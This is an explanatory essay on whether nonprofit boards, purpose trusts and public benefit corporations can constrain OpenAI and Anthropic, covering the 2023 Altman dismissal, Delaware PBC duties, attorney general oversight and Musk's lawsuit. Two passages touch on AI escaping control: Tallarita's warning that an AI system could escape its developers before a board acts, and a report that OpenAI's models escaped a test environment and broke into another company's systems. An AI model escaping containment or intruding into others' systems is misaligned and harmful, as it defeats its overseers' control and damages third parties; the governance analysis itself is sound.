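# Corporate law scholars on whether nonprofit boards, trusts and benefit corporations can constrain AI companies

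## The OpenAI crisis and the question it raised for corporate law

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that raise money from investors to develop artificial intelligence. Each also says its mission is to make AI that is safe and benefits humanity, which may at times require it to earn less than it could. Their founders adopted unusual legal structures so that people responsible for the mission could overrule people interested in profit. OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit at the top of the business, and Anthropic's founders gave a trust the power to elect most of the company's directors.

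In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. Legal scholars have argued ever since about whether nonprofit boards, trusts and benefit corporations can constrain a company that needs vast capital and depends on a small number of researchers any rival would gladly hire.

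### Ordinary corporate control and three departures from it

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect a board of directors, which appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the person or purpose they serve. In a business corporation those duties are owed to the stockholders, who can vote directors out or sue them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the goal of this arrangement as maximising value for stockholders. A chief executive who wants to give up revenue for safety therefore needs a board that agrees, and the board needs stockholders who will accept the decision.

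A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes, and at OpenAI they also chose their own successors. If such a nonprofit controls a for-profit subsidiary, investors can buy a share of the subsidiary's profits without getting a vote on who runs it.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and a public benefit named in its charter. By default, stockholders still elect the directors.

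Anthropic is a PBC that also has a trust. A trustee ordinarily manages property for particular people, the beneficiaries, but a purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead. Anthropic's purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special share that lets its trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trustees could elect four of the seven directors when Anthropic's stock began trading in November 2026.

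OpenAI now combines these forms, though its structure was different in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its business has been a PBC, OpenAI Group, since October 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the PBC's directors.

### OpenAI's original structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and to attract investors they created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that if the same multiple applied to the $13 billion Microsoft eventually invested, the cap would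 limit Microsoft's returns only after it had made $1.3 trillion.

The rules on control were stricter than the rules on money. The nonprofit's board governed the new company, whose main fiduciary obligation was to OpenAI's charter, a statement of its mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this obligation came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote on questions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, including payouts.

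On paper, then, the board had about as free a hand as corporate law can give.

### The events of 17 to 21 November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director without warning.

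On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said that day that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft, the largest investor, had received almost no notice.

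Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. He and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The board refused to reinstate Altman and instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman their own new research group and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them too.

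On Monday 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. On Tuesday the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive, though at first without a board seat, and OpenAI named a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer.

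The board kept its legal power throughout the crisis. Investors had no vote over the nonprofit's directors, no court intervened, and the directors who left did so by agreement. But the staff could quit, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many employees also held equity that they were about to sell at a valuation of some $86 billion, and outside investors were now backing away from the deal. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Altman had once told an interviewer the company's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. The board could keep Altman out only by losing most of the staff. Sutskever had helped to bring about the dismissal but then signed the letter, and he testified in 2026 that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam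 Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

Emilie Aguirre, a Duke law professor who studies companies with both a social purpose and a profit motive, said of governing them that "no one has figured out a great or reliable way" (*OpenAI Exposes the Clash of Governing Money and Mission*, Advisor Perspectives, 2023).

### Was the dismissal about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, they found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".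 They also criticised the directors for moving quickly, giving key stakeholders no notice, and holding no full inquiry at which Altman could answer them. They found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

The review's findings warrant some caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never published a full report. Later testimony nonetheless points much the same way. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost in May 2026, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according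 to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Some scholars still think safety concerns contributed to the crisis. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI's directors acted "apparently at least in part" because they thought the safety mission required it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) traces much of the trouble to tension among OpenAI's leaders over altruism, safety, research and profit.

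Considering the board's purpose resolves much of the disagreement. Its job was to check that the business served the mission, and it depended on the chief executive for most of what it knew. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A director could lose trust in Altman over something like that without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

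The crisis shows that a board with full legal authority can lose but, given the findings, it is weaker evidence that such a board must lose. The board never told staff and investors that it was stopping a specific hazard, so nobody knows how they would have responded if it had. It is also unclear how a board that had prepared its case and warned Microsoft would have fared.

### Tallarita's five lessons and his warning

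Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, published the best-known early analysis, *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), two weeks after Altman's return. He drew five lessons from the crisis and added "one dire warning". Matteo Gatti, a corporate law scholar, reviewed the article in June 2024 for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors discuss recent work they admire.

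Tallarita wrote that a company serious about its social purpose cannot rely on the ordinary model of control and must constrain the power of both investors and executives. Investors normally elect the directors, and executives run the business day to day, so a promise to the public that binds neither group lasts only as long as both want to keep it. OpenAI had gone further than most technology companies in constraining them, because its investors put their money into an entity that a nonprofit fully controlled.

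Tallarita's next lesson was that even such creative structures will struggle to contain the profit motive. He used the term "amoral drift", from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, to describe how companies with a social commitment tend to abandon it under market pressure. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, but it could have acquired most of what made OpenAI valuable by hiring Altman and his colleagues. Tallarita compared this to buying the company without paying its shareholders. OpenAI's constraints applied only to the organisation, so its staff could take their knowledge to a company without such constraints.

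Tallarita doubted that better drafting would solve the problem. According to Gatti's Jotwell review, he reasoned that the people who negotiated OpenAI's structure had large investments at stake and little incentive to write an airtight ban on pursuing profit. He also reasoned that a company that adopted such a ban would probably attract less capital than rivals that stayed vague on the point. Tallarita granted that a "waterproof" design might be possible. "So far, however, no corporate planner has come up with one," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors.

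The third lesson was that independence, the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, is not enough. A director with no shares and no ties to management has less reason to favour investors, but independence alone doesn't motivate the director to work hard for the public. Tallarita therefore wanted mechanisms that encourage directors to pursue the social goal, and he suggested outside scrutiny of their decisions and incentives tied to that goal. OpenAI's outside directors were independent in this sense. They held no equity in the company, and any work they did for its mission came from conviction.

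Tallarita's fourth suggestion was to make safety profitable, since the profit motive is so hard to suppress. He thought this was the best hope for private governance of AI safety, "if such a thing is achievable at all". Gatti notes that Tallarita offers no overall roadmap. The approach is also limited, because it helps with risks that customers, insurers or courts will make a company pay for, while the hard cases are those where being careful only costs the company money.

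The last lesson was about who sits on the board. Tallarita wanted AI companies to have more "cognitive distance" in the boardroom than conventional companies have, meaning a wider gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the technology's risks. He thought the board that fired Altman may have had too little because so many of its members were AI experts, and that the new board, with its more mainstream business figures, might also have too little. He asked for norms that "aggressively reward time commitment and robust open-minded discussion."

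Economists treat a company's founding documents as incomplete contracts, because no one can write down in advance what to do in every situation. Corporate law fills the gap by giving somebody residual control, the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens. Tallarita warned that residual control over an asset is useful only while the asset can be controlled. If an AI system escapes its developers' control, a board that wants to shut it down may be too late. He concluded that good corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase" but cannot replace public control of catastrophic risk. He had in mind extraordinary legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation or biohazards.

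In November 2023, OpenAI's AI was behaving as intended, yet its board could not enforce a routine personnel decision. People can undermine a board's authority long before AI does, which strengthens the case for outside regulation even without assuming runaway AI.

Gatti agrees with Tallarita about the limits of corporate governance and thinks they extend well past AI. He argues that boards can safely have wide discretion when the goal is to make money for investors, because pay packages and the markets for capital, labour and corporate control all push managers towards that goal, but nothing comparable pushes them towards social goals. Tallarita hopes that social goals can be aligned with profit, whereas Gatti thinks that unless someone finds a way to recalibrate managers' incentives, the only viable course is to write more specific contracts that impose social directives on the board. Possible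 experiments include letting stakeholders appoint directors with vetoes over sensitive matters and giving some stakeholders a right to sue. He acknowledges that corporate lawyers work for managers and investors, so nobody in the negotiations represents society. His approach also faces the problem Tallarita raises about capital, since investors may avoid the companies with the strictest contracts.

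Neither scholar thinks OpenAI's directors lacked legal authority. Stokel-Walker, looking back after three years, also distinguishes between having a legal right to intervene and actually intervening. Any structure meant to protect a safety mission therefore has to give an identifiable person or body the legal power to put safety ahead of profit, and that person or body has to be able to use the power successfully when investors, staff and business partners oppose it.

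## What directors must do and who can take them to court

The law that governs OpenAI and Anthropic gives directors plenty of room to hold back a profitable AI model for safety's sake, but it gives outsiders very little power to make them do so. To force that decision on a reluctant director, someone would have to show that the director has broken a duty and have the right to sue over it.

### Charities, ordinary companies and PBCs

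The directors of a charity must advance its mission, and they breach their duty if they sacrifice it to make money for somebody else. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI applies this rule to the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Members of the public normally cannot sue over such a breach, but state attorneys general do so on their behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

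Directors of an ordinary company work for the stockholders' financial benefit. They can still spend money on safety, because a disaster would be bad for business and judges rarely second-guess a disinterested board about what will pay in the long run. They have less freedom when they sell control of the company. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that directors must then seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and that courts examine their process more closely. Lawyers call this the Revlon doctrine, after a 1986 Delaware case.

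Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Its directors must serve a public purpose, as a charity's directors must, but only its stockholders can sue to enforce that duty.

### A duty to balance

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out directors' central duty, which is to balance stockholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter (formally, the certificate of incorporation). The section does not weight or rank the three, or set a minimum for any of them.

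Under Section 365(b), directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in striking the balance if they make an informed decision, have no conflicting interest in it, and choose something that at least one person of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve. The section also provides that directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by what the company does.

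Suppose that Anthropic's directors have to decide whether to delay a model by three months for more testing, at a cost of $1 billion in revenue. None of them has a personal conflict, and they read the safety team's report and the sales forecasts before they vote. A stockholder who sues over the revenue lost if they delay, or over the tests skipped if they release the model at once, will almost certainly fail, because a sensible person could have made either choice. A duty to balance therefore permits safety spending but rarely compels it. A plaintiff would have a real chance only in an extreme case, for instance if the board had never looked at the risks.

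Section 365(c) further reduces directors' legal risk. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in decisions about the balance. A failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director has a conflict or the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A stockholder who proved that an unconflicted board had failed to balance might therefore recover no money from its members.

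Stockholders may also struggle to find out how the board balanced competing interests. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to them on its public benefit only once every two years, and the PBC need not share the report with anyone else unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

### The first court decision: Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower had failed to raise equity, and its debt agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

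Two of MPower's lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to rescue the company. They already held $108.9 million of its debt and about 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of its nine directors. *Delaware Chancery*, a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, puts the new money at $20 million (2026). In return, the lenders wanted the right to convert their old and new debt into shares at $2.25 each, well below the price in MPower's 2021 funding round. Converting would give them about 85% of the company.

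MPower's board gave the decision to a special committee of three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser and approved the deal. Nobody asked the stockholders to vote. Current and former stockholders then sued. According to Morrison Foerster, another law firm, the plaintiffs alleged that the adviser had made no serious effort to find other financing and that Tilden Park's two directors had influenced the committee.

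Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claims. He held that PBC directors have no duty to maximise the sale price, because a duty to stockholders alone would contradict the three-way balance in section 365(a). He then found that the plaintiffs had not pleaded enough to overcome section 365(b). They conceded that the committee was disinterested. Cook read the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as a test for corporate waste, meaning an exchange so one-sided that no reasonable person would make it, and the plaintiffs did not argue that the deal was waste. They argued that the committee was uninformed, but only about whether a better price was available. Cook reasoned that they had to show an unreasonable failure to become informed about all three interests, and their complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was.

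Cook left open how closely judges should examine the sale of a PBC. In an ordinary sale of control, a Delaware court applies "enhanced scrutiny", which means it checks whether the directors acted reasonably. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) explains that Cook raised the possibility of "PBC enhanced scrutiny", under which a court would ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not have to decide whether to apply it, because the plaintiffs' case failed either way.

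Morrison Foerster thinks Cook's reasoning might let a director defeat a claim of being uninformed by showing that he or she had considered any one of the three interests. On that reading, a board that had studied only the price could be safe. The firm still advises boards to consider and document all three, and Wachtell Lipton (2026), which also advises companies, warns that choosing the PBC form is "not a free pass". Enhanced scrutiny would give a stockholder who cared about the mission a better chance of having a judge review how the board balanced the interests, at least when the company is sold.

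Nobody in the case argued on behalf of MPower's students. The plaintiffs wanted better terms for stockholders, and the statute protected directors who had handed control to two lenders. The same statute would protect an AI company's board if it took urgently needed money on terms that hurt the mission.

### What would have changed at Twitter

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the public benefit corporation (PBC) form in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In his view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, they would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing to sell, because he had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

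If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have weighed the sale's effect on users and public debate against the price and rejected Musk's offer. *Drakes Landing* supports Gadinis on this point. But the directors could also have weighed the same considerations and accepted the offer. Section 365(b) would have protected them either way.

### Who may sue over the balance

Only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

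Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83.00 each when it went public in November 2026. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as reported by Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Two per cent of the company would therefore be worth some $30 billion, so the $2 million test is the one that counts:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, or 24,097 whole shares.

Section 367 measures the value of the plaintiffs' shares on the day they sue, so the number of shares they need changes with the share price. At $50 a share, they would need 40,000. They can also combine their holdings, and at the offer price 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough. A pension fund could meet the test easily. OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so its stockholders need the full 2%. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that the company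 was worth about $500 billion and a 2% holding about $10 billion.

If criminals used an Anthropic model to hack a small business, and its owner had no Anthropic stock, she would fail the test in section 367. Under section 365(b), the harm to her would not mean that the directors owed her a duty. She might sue the company for negligence, but that claim would be about her own loss, not about whether the board had given safety enough weight. Buying $2 million of stock afterwards would probably not help her, because Delaware generally requires people who sue on a company's behalf to have owned stock when the directors made the decision.

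The people who can sue are therefore mostly investors, who usually want more profit. In May 2025 the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's plan to become a PBC. Its signatories called a PBC's obligation to pursue its public benefit "toothless in practice" and said that no stockholder had enforced one in any reported case. The signatories opposed OpenAI's plan, but the statute supports their point. *Drakes Landing* does not contradict it, because the plaintiffs in that case were not trying to enforce a mission.

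### OpenAI's exception for safety and security

OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan. Under pressure from them and from campaigners, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 the attorneys general said they would not object to the revised plan, but they attached conditions.

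Because of one condition, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. If OpenAI's directors faced the three-month delay described earlier, and the decision counted as a safety issue, a director who voted for immediate release to save the $1 billion would breach this rule. Section 365(b) might not protect that director, because it covers decisions that balance several interests and this rule allows directors to consider only one. On all other matters, the ordinary three-way duty applies.

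Much therefore depends on what counts as safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the clause but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. Nearly a year later, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not published its interpretation of the phrase. The campaigners also asked whether the nonprofit's safety committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

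### What the attorneys general can enforce

Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings can still act against the Foundation under charity law. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The Foundation's directors must use these powers for the mission. Not For Private Gain argued in a November 2025 statement that an attorney general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors kept OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

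California also has a signed agreement. Under it:

- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review these transactions and send the nonprofit the bill.
- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
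- Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

The San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Jennings obtained similar terms in Delaware, including advance notice of significant governance changes.

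These terms give the attorneys general information and a contract to sue on, which is more than charity law alone gave them. But the right to notice doesn't let them veto a change, so an attorney general who objected to one might have to ask a court to stop it. No stockholder, employee or member of the public can make the attorney general act. ProMarket (2024) argued, well before the agreement, that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. They did put real effort into OpenAI, though. Jennings's review lasted a year, and she hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California's office has since confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, according to a July commentary in Fortune (2026).

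An attorney general can also agree to loosen the terms. Jesse Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the October 2025 agreement should its structure get in the way of a stock market listing (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

### Is the mission enforceable in practice?

Michael Dorff is a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs, and Tyler Whitmer is a lawyer who helped to organise Not For Private Gain. Before OpenAI settled its terms, they set out their own test in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025). They pointed out that Delaware law lets a PBC's board choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit has chosen its members. They wanted OpenAI Group's certificate to give the mission absolute priority and to explain in more detail what safe and beneficial AI means.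 They also wanted an independent enforcer with the resources and incentives to protect the public, which could be the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts.

OpenAI met these demands only in part. The mission has priority only on safety and security, and the attorneys general can enforce it mostly through the nonprofit. OpenAI Group has adopted the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement says this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

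The May 2025 letter, which Dorff also signed, argued that firing directors for putting profit first might not help the nonprofit, because their replacements would owe the same duty to balance and might feel obliged to make the same choice. That probably overstates the difficulty, because section 365(b) would protect new directors who chose safety just as it had protected the old ones who chose profit. Under the default rules, then, the choice of directors matters more than the wording of their duty.

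Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, is more doubtful that legal form makes any difference. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation. She concludes that all three choose money over mission when the two conflict, and points to the vast sums they must raise. Her conclusion fits a statute that lets directors choose profit, but three companies are too few to show what any of them would have done under a different structure.

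The evidence from OpenAI's first year as a PBC is thin and mixed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. But in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee was involved in the decisions that led to this. In September, the campaigners also noted that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, with the deadline a month away.

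### Musk v. OpenAI and private enforcement

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, tried to enforce its mission without an attorney general. A donor who gives money for a particular charitable purpose can argue that the recipient holds it in trust for that purpose. Musk sued in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached such a trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a profit-making business, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026).

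The case depended on whether Musk had sued within a three-year time limit. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and OpenAI had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to end the case on this ground and left the dispute to the jury.

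On 18 May 2026 nine jurors decided unanimously, in about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

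The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Musk had any trust to enforce. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had none because his gifts came without conditions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

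A donor who had put written conditions on the gift and sued earlier might still win a case like this. Choosing when to sue would be difficult, because OpenAI changed in stages between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued at the first change would have had little harm to show, but waiting for clearer harm risked suing too late, as Musk did. The verdict rested on what Musk knew and when he knew it, so it does not settle whether an attorney general could win on the same facts.

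## Who appoints and removes the people who protect the mission

The law lets directors of a public benefit corporation favour safety or profit, and hardly anyone can sue over their decision, so it matters a great deal who appoints the directors. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint most of Anthropic's, and the company's founders have controlled the vote for the rest since its stock market listing in November 2026.

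### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

The Foundation can also remove OpenAI Group's directors, and Fried and Reiter note that it can veto major transactions. Investors cannot vote on either body's directors.

Stokel-Walker reports that the agreement with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Without this power, the Foundation would have to replace the PBC's directors and wait for the new ones to act, by which time the model might be public.

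But the committee doesn't make the routine decision to release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and Altman or a substitute decides whether the model is safe enough. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of a problem in time and overrule that decision.

Most of the people who would have to confront the business also help run it. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation put all but one of its directors on the PBC's board. A director might therefore approve a launch plan at one meeting and have to judge it for the nonprofit at another. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants.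 But she said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board, and he attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This seems a sensible compromise, because directors with no link to the business would depend on management for information, as the directors who dismissed Altman did, and an observer can hear the discussion without sharing responsibility for the decision.

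Jesse Fried is less reassured. He told Gioino that Altman selected the current board himself and that it is no more constrained than the 2023 board was. He doesn't expect it to do "anything crazy" soon, but he worries that its members' successors, over decades, may get on less well with management.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust's special share, called Class T, has no claim on profits and no vote on general stockholder matters. The trustees can generally use it to elect and remove their directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. This could matter in a serious dispute, because the trust can freely fill only three of the seven board seats and so has no guaranteed majority.

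Trustees choose other trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one vacancy in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They hold no equity, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

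The case for such a trust is that directors of an ordinary PBC need stockholders' votes to keep their seats, whereas a trust can let trustees with no money at stake elect most of the board. John Morley, a law professor who helped design the trust, wrote that the trustees, like the directors, must use their powers to combine the pursuit of profit with the mission. So they must balance the two, and they have no rule like OpenAI's that puts the mission alone first on safety issues. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

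Accounts of the trust's power differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes an opaque trust that can stop company decisions. But in its October filing, Anthropic says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Both can be true if the trustees act through the directors they elect. Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation also required the company to warn the trust about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The warning would give the trust's directors time to object.

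### Fried and Reiter's case against insulated guardians

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed people who can override investors to protect a company's mission, such as the Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees. Critics usually fear that guardians will do too little, because guardians gain nothing personally by pursuing the mission and are under constant pressure from founders, investors and employees with equity to put profit first.

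Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians don't answer to investors or share their losses, so they may take a step that badly damages the company. If the company then reacts against them, the step may also damage the mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble", and name the risk of it after Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about twenty years they settled disputes with Unilever privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents organised boycotts, and several American states sold pension fund holdings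 worth almost $1 billion in total. An activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever fought several lawsuits. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever responded by overriding the directors and giving the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025.

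Fried and Reiter interpret OpenAI's crisis the same way. The directors who dismissed Altman nearly destroyed the investors' stake, and prominent researchers such as Sutskever and Murati later left to start rival companies. The directors may have thought Altman could not lead a safe company, but they ended up with him in charge and fewer people around him who shared their concern. Fried told Gioino that he was judging the result, not accusing the directors of being bad people or even of having done the wrong thing.

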